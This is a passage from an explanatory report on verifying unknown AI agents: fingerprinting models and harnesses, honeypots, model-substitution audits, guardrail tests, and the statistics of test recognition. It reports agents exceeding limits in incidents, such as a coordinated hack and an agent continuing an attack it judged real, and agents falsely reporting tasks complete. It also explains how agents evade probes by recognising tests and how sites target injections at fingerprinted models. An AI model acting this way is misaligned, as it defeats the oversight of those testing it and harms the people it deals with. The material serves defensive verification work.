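δ(g) = average of TV(g(A), g(A′)) over all pairs of different configurations A and A′.

A configuration is a model with its harness, and *g*(*A*) is the distribution of what configuration *A* enters at gate *g*. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

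In the earlier animal question, GPT-5.6-Luna chose the giraffe in 100% of trials, while Claude-Sonnet-5 chose it in 10% and the elephant in 90%. The total variation (TV) distance between them is therefore (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9. The distance is 1 for the game-token question and 0 for the rainbow question. With two equally likely candidates, the best possible guess from one answer is correct with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 95% for the animal question.

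Nobody can calculate δ exactly for a gate that accepts free text, because there are too many possible texts. Pasquini and colleagues instead let agents attack a draft of the trap, then ask a language model to sort the records by attacker. Another model revises the trap based on how well the sorting worked. The researchers also ask the attacking agents afterwards whether they suspected a honeypot.

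The trap produces two kinds of evidence about the model. The first is the name the agent gives. Agents often give a false name first, and 13 of the 15 tested models at some point gave the name of the same retired Claude model. The trap therefore rejects any name on a list of common false ones and prompts the agent again, and the system accepts the first plausible name that isn't on the list. That name was correct in 89% of runs.

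The second kind is the agent's writing style. The system breaks the text into sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to distinctive ones, and compares the result with averages from known models. It can add a new model from a few samples of its writing.

A classifier that used both the names agents gave for themselves and their writing identified the right one of 15 models in 90% to 92% of runs on two traps, including in tests with harnesses and tasks it had not seen before. Most of this success came from the names, which alone gave 88% and 90% accuracy on the two traps. Writing alone gave 36% to 54%, which is well above the 7% expected from guessing but too low to identify a single attacker with confidence.

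Operators who know about the traps can tell their agents to lie. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by instructing six models never to reveal their identity and to give a particular false name. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%, and the combined method's accuracy also fell to 8% because it accepted any plausible name. Writing style alone still identified 77% of the agents, compared with 81% without the instruction. This test was easier than the one with 15 models because it used a single task and the references covered every model, harness and task in it.

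Pasquini and colleagues suggest believing a declared name only if the database has writing samples from that model. This raised the combined accuracy to 79%, because the three false names in the test belonged to models outside the database. An operator could get around the rule by choosing the name of a model in the database. The agents in the test were told to hide only their names, and writing style would be much less useful for identification if an operator had a second model rewrite everything the agent sends.

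### Recognising the harness

The harness has little influence on writing style, but it processes text before and after the model does. Pasquini and colleagues exploit this with a decoy control system for a fleet of computers. Its log contains three working credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide parts of passwords and similar secrets before the model sees them, and each has its own rules:

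| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Shown whole | Masked | Shown whole | Shown whole |
| Token in two parts | Masked | Shown whole | Shown whole | Shown whole |
| Token in three parts | Masked | Masked | Shown whole | Shown whole |

If the agent logs in with the complete three-part token, its harness cannot be Hermes Agent or OpenClaw with their usual settings. If it tries a shortened token, the way the token was shortened can identify the harness that masked it.

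The decoy also waits 150 seconds before answering one request. Some harnesses stop a command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model continue with something else. A third probe gives the agent several computers to check. If the checks arrive at the same time, the harness probably runs tool calls in parallel. For each observation, the system lists the harnesses that would behave that way, then keeps only those on every list.

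This identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. About half of the correct results came from observations that were each enough to identify the harness, and none of those observations was wrong. The others relied on weaker signs that the model could also have caused, for example by requesting its checks one at a time. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the experiment cannot separate that harness's effects from the model's. The rules also come from default settings in the harnesses' source code, and an operator can change those settings.

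### Watching an agent browse

A website can fingerprint an agent without requesting anything from it. Lugoloobi and colleagues embedded a small program in web pages to record every click, scroll and keystroke with its time. Fourteen models answered questions on Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon, all through the same harness. The researchers then tested whether a classifier could identify the model from 41 measurements, such as the pause before the first action, the depth of scrolling and the positions of clicks.

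The paper's highest F1 score, 96%, is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. Parts of the text mislabel it as a macro F1, which is an average over all the models. The macro F1 over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks, or about ten times better than guessing. The score rises during a visit, from 27% after ten recorded events to 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

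Timing was the most informative feature, so adding random pauses is an easy defence for an agent to try. The pauses sharply reduced the score of a classifier trained on normal visits. But when Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained the classifier on visits with pauses, its score mostly recovered, because it relied less on timing and more on the agents' actions.

Identification is harder still for the website when the harness changes. A classifier trained on visits through one harness performed little better than chance on visits through another, though training on both brought the macro F1 back to between 74% and 81%. A change of task can also make a classifier fail. One recognised Qwen3.5-27B with an F1 score of 91% on one set of Wikipedia questions but only 2% on a different set. Lugoloobi and colleagues recommend training on several tasks from the same site. A shop owner knows roughly what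 visitors want to do on the site but can't control which harness they use.

The classifier was also weak at detecting unfamiliar models, usually doing only slightly better than chance. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognise when the classifier had a reference for it. Without one, the classifier did worse than chance at identifying it as unfamiliar on three of the four task sets, because the model's visits looked too much like those of other models.

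### Checking whether a provider serves the right model

Fingerprints can also help a customer who suspects that its provider, or a relay service, is charging for an expensive model and serving a cheaper one. This kind of check, called a model-substitution audit, needs only the customer's normal access, unlike cryptographic proofs and signed responses.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, present LIDAR, an audit for coding agents. The customer runs the harness on its own machine and gives the remote model three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

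- **Verification:** The agent fixes a faulty function. In one version it decides for itself whether to test the result, and in the other the instructions require a test.
- **Recovery:** The agent runs some tests and fixes an error. In one version, the first run fails with a temporary error that has nothing to do with the code.
- **Conflict:** The agent changes a function according to written requirements. In one version, an outdated test contradicts them.

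Different models may write the same final program, but they take different steps to reach it. In one comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and finished, Kimi K2.7 reread the file before finishing, and MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests. LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements and compares them with 15 earlier sets of runs from each candidate. It gives less weight to a difference if runs of the same model often differ in that way.

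LIDAR picked the correct model from 24 candidates 91.4% of the time in OpenCode, 96.3% in mini-swe-agent and 98.9% in OpenHands. When Wang and colleagues used LLMmap through the same harnesses, it was correct only 45% to 57% of the time. A harness adds its own instructions and changes what the model sees, so questions designed for direct access to a model are much less useful.

The results were worse when some runs came from models for which LIDAR had no reference. It correctly identified 71% to 76% of the runs from models with a reference and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of the runs from models without one. The average of the correct identification and correct rejection rates, which Wang and colleagues call balanced accuracy, was about 80%. At these identification rates, an honest provider would fail a single audit about a quarter of the time, so a customer should repeat the audit before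 accusing the provider.

The supplier can use LIDAR to check its own purchasing agent's provider if the model can also do programming tasks through one of the tested harnesses. It can't use LIDAR on the dealer's agent, because the method requires control of the harness and a complete record of each run. Wang and colleagues have not tested LIDAR with unknown harnesses or with agents that switch between models.

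Ordinary conversation may also reveal an agent's hidden system prompt and underlying model. Wang and colleagues cite research on conversational forensics, which infers both from several turns of text. For the supplier, a match with a prompt used in a known fraud would be more useful than the model's name. But prompt matching would not expose a fraudster whose prompt contains only ordinary sales instructions.

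### Why an honest model can look like a substitute

A reference fingerprint usually comes from short, fresh sessions, while a working agent may have hours of conversation in its context. *Contagious Fingerprints* reports that long conversations can make an honest model look as if someone had replaced it. A long negotiation gives the supplier more text to analyse, but it also makes the dealer's agent less like the reference.

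CAPTA's experiments show that even a modest change of context can alter a model's answers. When asked to choose a museum exhibit in a neutral setting, MiniMax-M3 most often picked the dinosaur. During a flight search, it picked something related to space in nine out of ten answers. Combining ten questions kept overall accuracy near 99%, because the change of task affected some questions more than others.

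The test format had a larger effect. Yan and colleagues also gave seven models ten questions at a time and compared the answers with references collected one question at a time. After three batches, average accuracy was 74%, and one model was never identified correctly. Accuracy rose to 99.9% when they collected new references in the same batch format. The questions and models had not changed, so the format mismatch had caused the low accuracy.

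A website can collect references in the format it plans to use, but it can't reproduce a stranger's system prompt, memory or earlier conversations because it doesn't know them. A poor match should therefore count as only weak evidence of substitution until the verifier has tried the same model under similar conditions. If possible, the verifier should ask for a fresh session.

The test may reject an honest model or accept a dishonest operator. *Contagious Fingerprints* also finds that probes can be recognised. A provider that recognises an audit can send the audit's requests to the model it advertises and everything else to a cheaper one, which is the relay attack described in earlier sections. Wang and colleagues did not test LIDAR against such selective routing. They cite GhostPrint, a study in which a provider could train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

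Agents recognise some forms of probe more easily than others. Pasquini and colleagues compared their MCP trap with planted text that told the agent to report its model. The planted text never produced a correct name in 30 runs, and the agents identified it as a prompt injection in every run that could be assessed. The trap's required field produced the correct name in 14 of 15 runs, and no agent treated the field as hostile during the attack. CAPTA's questions also passed unnoticed, as none of the agents refused them. In both cases, the agents had no reason to expect fingerprinting. Yan and colleagues expect that users will learn to refuse or give misleading answers.

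### A service can fingerprint its visitors

CAPTA presents its questions as an attack that a service can make on a visiting agent. A verifier could use the same questions to check an unknown agent, but a dishonest metals dealer could also put them on its website to find out which model the supplier uses.

That information is valuable because models differ greatly in how well they resist prompt injection, as the *Agent Trust Infrastructure* tests showed. A dealer who knows the model can choose text that has already worked on it and show it only to that model, instead of trying generic injections and risking that each failure may alert someone. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that an auditor who visits with a different model would then see a harmless page.

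They add that a site could use the identification to give an expensive model confusing pages that raise its computing costs, or to show false product information only to certain models. Yan and colleagues mention a similar practice called cloaking, in which a shop shows fake promotions to AI agents and the normal page to human visitors. Neither paper carried out such an attack after identifying a model, so neither measured the additional damage. Answering the 10 to 30 CAPTA questions used for identification costs the visitor between 5 and 14 cents at the highest prices among the tested models.

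To protect itself, the supplier could set its harness to refuse verification questions from unfamiliar sites, though it would then lose access to some honest ones. The harness could instead send all such questions to a different model from the one that reads the site's pages. Yan and colleagues suggest mixing their questions with real CAPTCHAs to catch agents that answer at random, but this wouldn't expose a second model that answers everything properly. Hiding the model from a site that records clicks is harder, since random pauses and uniform browsing instructions both failed once the classifier had been trained on them. Limiting what a hijacked purchasing agent can do is a more dependable protection.

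### What the model's name says about intent

Identifying an agent's software may not help tell whether the agent is hostile, since hostile and benign agents can run the same software. Suppose, for illustration, that 12% of hostile agents and 10% of benign ones run a certain model. The likelihood ratio for hostility is then 1.2. If one agent in a hundred is hostile, learning that an agent runs this model raises the probability that it is hostile from 1% to about 1.2%, even if the fingerprint is perfectly accurate.

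The same applies to software that has been used in attacks. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which the security firm Palo Alto Networks found that the attacker used DeepSeek and Hermes Agent. A defender who finds the same pair in another break-in has a lead worth following. But Hermes Agent has more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, so a marketplace that excluded everyone who uses it would turn away many honest participants. A fingerprint also doesn't identify an agent's owner, because many customers use the same model.

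A mismatch can be more informative. If the dealer's card lists one model for its agent and repeated tests in fresh sessions indicate another, the claim is probably false. The dealer isn't necessarily dishonest, since its provider or a relay may have switched the model without telling it. The supplier can reasonably ask for an explanation and withhold the advance payment until it gets one.

Knowing the model is most useful when someone has already tested how it behaves. If the dealer's model has a record of following planted instructions, the supplier should confirm any new bank account with a human at the dealer, even if it doesn't doubt the dealer's honesty. If tests have shown that the model deceives trading partners without being told to, the supplier has a reason to avoid it whoever operates it. The fingerprint only shows that those results probably apply to this agent.

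## Testing an unknown agent for hostile intent

The supplier can use a model's name to look up how that model behaved in other people's tests. It can also run its own test on the dealer's agent by creating a situation in which a hostile agent would probably act differently from a benign one. Security engineers have long done this with honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do. Anyone who logs in to a decoy server on the open internet is suspect, because nobody has a legitimate reason to do so. But the dealer's agent has a legitimate reason to deal with the supplier, so the test has to distinguish hostility from ordinary mistakes.

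### Building a test of conduct

Suppose the supplier gives the dealer's agent access to a shared folder containing a drawing of the tubes the supplier needs and a file with what looks like the password to its accounts system. The password opens only a decoy that records every action. An agent that logs in and copies the customer list has done far more than it needs to sell tubing. A benign agent that needs a delivery address might also log in, expecting to find one there, then read the address and leave. The agent's actions after logging in are therefore better evidence of intent than the login itself. A note beside the password saying who may use it also makes an innocent explanation for logging in less likely.

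An opportunity to exceed permission works similarly. The folder holds quotes from rival dealers, and the supplier's message allows the agent to open only the drawing, but no software enforces this. A dishonest agent reads the quotes and sets its price just below the lowest, but a careless agent may also read them because it opens every file while searching for the drawing. A price cut immediately afterwards is therefore stronger evidence of dishonesty than the access itself.

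Agents of honest operators sometimes break much more serious limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. An agent that fails a permission test may be dangerous even if its operator means no harm.

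To test an agent with a conflicting instruction, the supplier adds an instruction to the drawing's notes for any AI agent to include a certain harmless word in its reply. The dealer never asked for this, so an agent that includes the word follows planted instructions, and a thief could hijack it the same way. The careless benign agent fails this test, while a fraudster's agent passes if its model resists injection. The test therefore measures vulnerability to hijacking and reveals almost nothing about the operator. It can also backfire, because the planted line reveals that the surroundings are hostile to any agent that notices it, as agents did in the tests by Pasquini and colleagues.

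The supplier can also set a task whose correct answer it already knows, such as checking an invoice for errors. A dishonest agent doesn't report errors that favour the dealer, while a careless one skips the check and reports that the total is correct. In their experiment on Discord, Shapira and colleagues saw several agents report a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

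Testing an agent with errors in both directions helps to separate carelessness from dishonesty. Suppose a supplier sends 20 invoices, ten that overcharge and ten that undercharge. An agent that misses four of each is careless, but carelessness is a poor explanation if an agent misses nine overcharges and no undercharges.

Failing a test is stronger evidence of hostility when benign agents rarely fail it. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of hostile agents and 4% of benign ones would use the decoy password. Using it then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of hostility. If 20% of benign agents would use it, the ratio falls to 2. In both cases, leaving the password alone is only weak evidence that an agent is benign. With the first pair of figures, its likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.96, or about 0.63. The supplier can estimate the benign rate by running the test on agents it already trusts.

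### What decoys have caught

Researchers began to build honeypots for AI agents in late 2024. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up servers that accepted logins over SSH, the usual way to control a remote computer, and hid instructions for language models in the text that the servers returned:

1. The login message asks any language model to enter the meaningless command "cat8193".
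2. The output of a common command adds that "cat8193" needs a key, the name of the first US president.
3. A visitor that enters "Washington" receives a request for a poem about its purpose on the server.

An ordinary attack script cannot understand these requests, but a human can. Because humans need time to read and type, Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. In their own trials, agents running GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

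In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents. At least one of the eight was probably human, because it followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents, three of which also passed the timing test. The 14 detections came from seven addresses.

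These counts are less than one in a million, but the method finds only agents that obey planted text, so it misses more agents as models learn to resist such text. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする"ハッカーほいほい"が有能過ぎた* reports that direct prompt injection failed in all eight attempts by the security firm NebuSec against ARTEX, an open-source framework that uses AI agents to find and exploit security holes. NebuSec's public decoys still recorded five verified sessions from attack agents in November 2026, two of them from ARTEX.

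Attackers' interest in AI systems grew quickly in 2026. In the autumn of 2025, the security firm GreyNoise put decoy servers online that offered agents tools through MCP, including one that imitated a developer's server with an exposed key. According to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), nobody tried an attack specific to the protocol. About 1,000 sources reached another decoy MCP server that ran from May to July 2026. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* reports that 596 of them communicated over MCP and 24 went on to exploit the server. Attackers later tried three stolen credentials on a live AWS account.

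Totals like these count attacks on AI systems, whatever software carried them out. The same is true of the figures in *OllamaDrama* (2026), whose decoy language-model servers logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses in 84 days, and of the attempted exploits AWS recorded on MadPot, its worldwide network of decoys. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports about 680,000 attempts against widely used AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and about 6.2 million in the third.

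Deciding whether a particular attacker is an agent takes closer study. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes one MadPot case in which the visitor read the tool descriptions on a decoy MCP server. It called the right tool to steal decoy credentials within 348 milliseconds and tested them within ten seconds. It then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It tried five ways to remove the fake data, and its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy.

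AWS concluded with "moderate confidence" that this was an autonomous agent. A human would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and a fixed script could not have called them. The visitor's hostile purpose is much clearer than whether it was an agent, because a careless visitor would not set up scheduled tasks to keep its access to a stranger's server. A long sequence of actions like this is the best way to resolve the ambiguity of a single login.

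Some decoys have captured an agent's instructions by posing as a model. Attackers often run their agents on stolen access to other people's models, which saves money and hides the attackers' identity. If an agent picks a decoy as its model, it sends its prompts to the decoy. Symantec captured one agent's full instruction set this way in the summer of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the instructions included about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval.

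From 3 October to 5 November 2026, MadPot sensors similarly captured requests containing the working memory of ARTEX agents, as CJ Moses reports on Amazon's security blog. The agents stole keys to AI services, checked that they worked and pooled them to pay for more model use, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Captured instructions are far stronger evidence of intent than any test of conduct, but the supplier can't obtain them this way because the dealer's agent has no reason to send its model requests to the supplier.

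### Testing for a claimed guardrail

The dealer may claim that a guardrail screens everything its agent receives or sends. Attestation can support this claim if the operator has suitable hardware. *Peering Behind the Shield*, by Yang, Wu and colleagues, describes AP-Test, a method that needs only a conversation with the agent.

The method relies on different guardrails making different mistakes. To test for Llama Guard 3, for example, a program puts 32 tokens of odd text in front of each of 50 simple questions. It adjusts the odd text until Llama Guard 3 wrongly classifies the whole message as unsafe while a separate safety scorer still rates it as harmless. An agent that uses Llama Guard 3 should then refuse many messages that other agents answer. To test a guardrail that screens replies, the verifier asks the agent to repeat the message exactly, so that the odd text appears in the reply.

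If the guardrail on its own rejects a share *r*ₜ of the messages and the agent refuses a share *r*, the match score is

MS = (min(r, rₜ) / rₜ)^λ.

Yang and colleagues set λ to 2 and conclude that the guardrail is present if the score is above 0.5. If Llama Guard 3 rejects 80% of the messages and the dealer's agent refuses 40%, the score is (0.4/0.8)², or 0.25, and the dealer's claim looks doubtful.

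The AP-Test study tested for four open-source guardrails in agents built on two language models. Each model was used in 11 agents, one without a guardrail and ten with different ones, and AP-Test classified all of them correctly. It also correctly classified 36 agents with various combinations of input and output guardrails. However, a positive result can mean that the agent uses a guardrail related to the one being tested for. Two guardrails derived from the original Llama Guard scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the input test for Llama Guard.

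The score measures whether the agent refuses at least as often as the guardrail would, so an agent that refuses every strange-looking message scores 1. A verifier should correct for this by having the supplier send the same questions with random odd text as a control. The method also needs a copy of the guardrail to work on, and Yang and colleagues leave rule-based filters and closed commercial guardrails to future work.

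A correct positive result is weak evidence of intent, because a fraudster can install Llama Guard 3 without hurting his business. He can also relay the test messages to a guarded model. An honest dealer may refuse the test, since an attacker who knows which guardrail an agent uses can write text that gets past it.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the dealer's agent passes every test. If its true rate of misbehaviour in such tests is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided the trials are independent. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

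(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 60 clean trials the bound is about 5%, and after 300 it is about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The bound means that an agent with a misbehaviour rate of 5% or more would pass all 60 trials less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of cases would pass all 60 trials 55% of the time (0.99^60). To bring the bound down to one in 1,000, the supplier would need about 3,000 clean trials, more than most tubing sellers would accept.

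Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the supplier sends the same question 60 times and the agent answers almost identically each time, the supplier has learned little more than it would from one trial. Trials in one long conversation also influence each other, because the agent can read its earlier answers.

The bound applies only to situations like those in the trials. A fraudster may deliver every order under €500 and keep the first deposit above €10,000, and 60 small orders would then provide no evidence about the large one. Clean trials also don't cover a later hijacking, unless they included the kind of planted text that the thief uses. The supplier should draw its trials from the situations where it has the most to lose.

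### When the agent recognises the test

A hostile agent can behave well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose it recognises a probe with probability *d* and otherwise misbehaves with probability *m*. One probe catches it with probability (1 − *d*)*m*. If recognition is independent from probe to probe, the chance that *n* probes catch it at least once is

1 − (1 − (1 − d)m)^n.

With *m* = 0.2, *d* = 0.9 and *n* = 50, each probe has a 2% chance of success, and together they catch the agent about 64% of the time. The result is much worse if the agent recognises either all the probes or none of them. The supplier then has only the 10% of cases in which the agent notices nothing, and the chance of detection is

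(1 − d) × (1 − (1 − m)^n).

| Number of probes | Agent recognises none | Recognises each with probability 0.9, independently | Recognises all with probability 0.9, otherwise none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 64% | 10% |
| 150 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 10% |

In the last column, extra probes don't help after the first few because the probes share clues. If all fifty come from one account or follow one template, an agent that identifies one identifies them all. Varied probes from separate accounts bring the supplier closer to the middle column. More realistic probes help in both cases. If *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, fifty independent probes catch the agent more than 99% of the time, and the all-or-none figure rises to 50%.

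Recognition also weakens the rule of three. Sixty clean trials limit the rate the supplier can observe, (1 − *d*)*m*, to about 5%. If *d* is 0.9 and recognition is independent, the agent could still misbehave in almost half the cases it believes are real.

Several measurements suggest that *d* can be high, though none gives its value for a trading agent. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, which means that, given a random test and a random real case, it rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Humans reached 0.92. Both did better on agent transcripts than on chats.

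The researchers asked the models to judge whether they were being tested, but a model can also raise the question unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester. This figure is a poor guide to how often the model suspected a test, because a model can suspect one without saying so.

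How well an agent recognizes a honeypot depends heavily on its operator's instructions. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment with Rouxii, an agent that attacks computer systems to test their security. With a prompt that listed clues to look for, it identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases, compared with 19% without the prompt. The same model can have a low *d* under one operator and a high one under another, and the supplier doesn't know which operator it is facing. *Honeyval* (2026), an evaluation of decoy web services, accounts for such recognition by letting its attacking agents report a honeypot and leave.

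Ordinary attack scripts look for decoys too. Researchers in Prague ran eleven honeypots for fifteen days in 2026, and 2,178 of the 177,622 logged-in sessions checked whether the server really executed commands. Help Net Security's *Non-interactive SSH attacks dominate after login* (2026) describes checks such as doing simple arithmetic and writing a file and reading it back. These checks can expose decoys that use a language model to imitate a server, because the model's output can look plausible but be wrong.

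An agent that suspects it is being tested may still misbehave. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity evaluation with internet access and with the providers' safeguards switched off. According to Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 at first considered in its reasoning log that the whole internet might be simulated. It later concluded that the software platform GitHub and the consequences were probably real, yet it continued to attack a real developer's project. Some agents may misbehave in a test because they believe nothing is at stake, but this one continued after it had dropped that belief. A verifier would therefore be unwise to excuse a failed test because the agent had recognised it as a test.

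### Cohen's argument about virus detection

Fred Cohen (1984), in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments*, argued that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. The argument assumes that such a detector exists and derives a contradiction. Call the detector *D*, and suppose it always finishes and is always right. Someone can then write a program *P* that contains a copy of *D* and applies it to *P* itself:

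```
Program P:
    if D(P) = "virus":       stop
    if D(P) = "not a virus": infect another program
```

If *D* classifies *P* as a virus, *P* stops and infects nothing. If *D* classifies *P* as harmless, *P* infects another program. *D* is wrong in both cases, so no detector can be right about every program. The same argument applies to agents if "infect another program" becomes "keep the deposit and deliver nothing".

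The result rules out a perfect and universal test, but it still allows a detector that is right about most of the programs people write, or one that sometimes returns "unknown". A verifier can also avoid all false acceptances by rejecting every agent it can't prove safe, but it will then turn away many honest ones.

Cohen's argument does not apply to bounded tests. The supplier can run trials to find out whether the dealer's agent misbehaves in 60 particular situations within 100 steps each, at least for those runs. In principle, someone could try every message up to a fixed length, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens. The supplier therefore has to test a tiny sample, and sampling would be a problem even if Cohen had been wrong.

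The practical counterpart of the program *P* is an attacker with a private copy of the test, who can change his agent until it passes, just as an operator can search for an open-source guardrail's errors in advance. If the supplier keeps its probes secret and draws new ones for each stranger, the attacker has to prepare without seeing the exact test. Some hostile agents will still pass, as Cohen's argument guarantees.

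### What evasion costs the attacker

People often respond to all these limits by arguing that an imperfect test can still be worth running, because evading it restricts what an agent can do. To pass, a hostile agent has to behave honestly whenever a situation might be a probe. If the supplier's probes look like ordinary orders, the fraudster has to deliver on ordinary orders or risk exposure.

A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Let a share *q* of the orders that an agent receives be probes, and suppose the agent cheats whenever it takes an order for genuine. If it never mistakes a genuine order for a probe, the average number of successful frauds before a probe catches it is

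(1 − q) / (q(1 − d)).

If one order in ten is a probe and the fraudster recognises none of them, he succeeds nine times on average before a probe catches him. If he recognises 90% of the probes, he succeeds 90 times. Victims' complaints would usually stop him earlier, so probes add most where frauds take a long time to discover. The formula overstates his successes, because a more suspicious agent will mistake some genuine orders for probes and have to fill them honestly. Probes can continue after admission, alongside monitoring of the whole group.

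The reply is weaker if attackers can reuse each other's evasion methods. In the Rouxii experiment, evasion took only a better prompt, which others can copy. However, the honeypots in that experiment were open source, so their telltale signs were public. If a verifier writes its own probes and replaces them frequently, copied lists of clues become less useful.

Many attackers also don't check for traps. In the Prague study, only about 1.2% of the logged-in sessions checked whether the server really ran commands, although such a check takes less than a second. The supplier can put a decoy password in a folder with almost no effort, and it will catch some of the fraudsters who take no precautions. It won't catch a fraudster who leaves the password alone and waits for a large deposit.

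## Finding hostile members of a group of agents

An agent can pass every test before admission and still cheat once it starts working with others. Suppose the bicycle supplier, the metals dealer and a freight company each send an agent to a shared workspace to plan a production run, and the plan fails. The platform can now compare the agents with one another and examine the result of their joint work, which no entry test could offer. But several agents could have caused the failure, and perhaps none of them meant to.

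### Inferring hidden roles from joint results

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in the board game *The Resistance: Avalon*. Three of the five players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. The spies and one Resistance player, called Merlin, know who is on which side, but the other two players know only their own role. Each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and all five vote openly on the proposal. The members of an approved team then secretly choose success or failure. Resistance players must choose success, and a single choice of failure makes the mission fail. Everyone learns how many members chose failure, but not which ones.

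The researchers' program, DeepRole, keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible assignments of roles. (There are ten possible pairs of spies, and two special roles multiply these by six.) After each event it updates the probabilities with a form of Bayes' rule:

P(ρ | h) ∝ P(ρ) × c(h, ρ) × π₁(h, ρ) × … × π₅(h, ρ).

Here ρ is an assignment of roles and *h* is everything the players have seen. Each π is the probability that one player would have acted as it did if ρ were true. DeepRole takes these probabilities from strategies it computes partly by playing against itself. The factor *c* is 0 if the history rules the assignment out and 1 otherwise. DeepRole needs this factor because it calculates each player's probability separately. For example, if a two-player mission fails, either player could be an honest one who chose success, but they can't both be.

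A smaller game shows the arithmetic. Agents A, B and C share a job, and exactly one of them is hostile. A proposes that A and B do the work. A and C vote for the proposal, B votes against it, and the job fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile agent votes for a team it belongs to 90% of the time and then sabotages the job 80% of the time. All other votes are in favour 60% of the time. Since the three agents start out equally suspect, only the likelihoods matter:

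```
               A votes   B votes   C votes   Job
               yes       no        yes       fails
A hostile:     0.9    ×  0.4    ×  0.6    ×  0.8   =  0.1728
B hostile:     0.6    ×  0.1    ×  0.6    ×  0.8   =  0.0288
C hostile:     impossible, since A and B would both be honest
```

Dividing by the total gives an 86% probability that A is hostile and a 14% probability that B is. The failure rules out C but doesn't distinguish A from B. Their votes make A the more likely suspect, because a hostile B would probably have voted for a team that included it.

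Clearing C depends on the rule that honest players never fail, which doesn't hold for real agents. The middle column below assumes that each honest agent spoils a job by mistake 10% of the time. The last column also starts with a 70% chance that nobody is hostile, instead of assuming that someone is.

| | Honest agents never fail | Honest agents fail 10% of the time | Perhaps nobody is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
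| A is hostile | 86% | 76% | 42% |
| B is hostile | 14% | 13% | 7% |
| C is hostile | 0% | 12% | 6% |
| Nobody is hostile | Excluded | Excluded | 45% |

The votes and the failure are the same, but the most likely explanation is now an honest mistake. A platform that uses the method without estimating its agents' error rate will accuse an agent after every failed job.

DeepRole won 60.0% of 80 games on a public Avalon site when it took the fifth seat beside four humans, while humans in that seat won 48.1% of 1,675. Its advantage is less certain on the Resistance side, which has to find the spies. It won 51.4% of its 37 games on that side, compared with 40.3% for humans, but with so few games the difference could easily be chance. DeepRole played at this level using only votes and mission results, without sending or reading chat messages.

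A platform could apply the method to an outsider's agent because the method uses only recorded decisions and results. However, the platform would also need estimates of how honest and hostile agents behave. In Avalon, these come from the rules and practice games, but an open marketplace has no comparable source.

### Friends and foes by their reactions

*Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) defines friendliness by how an agent's environment, which may include other agents, reacts to the agent's private strategy, rather than by assigned roles. An indifferent environment behaves the same regardless of the strategy. A friendly one uses information about the strategy to raise the agent's payoff, and an adversarial one uses it to lower the payoff.

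One example is a gambling machine with two arms that hides a reward behind one arm in each of 1,000 rounds. One player chooses arms by flipping a coin. Another pulls the first arm 500 times and then the second arm 500 times. Both use each arm about equally often, so a machine that places rewards without regard to who is playing pays them the same on average. If the machine can predict the second player's choices, it can put the reward where he will find it or where he won't.

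The probability that the environment makes choice *z* is

P(z) = Q(z) × e^(βU(z)) / N,

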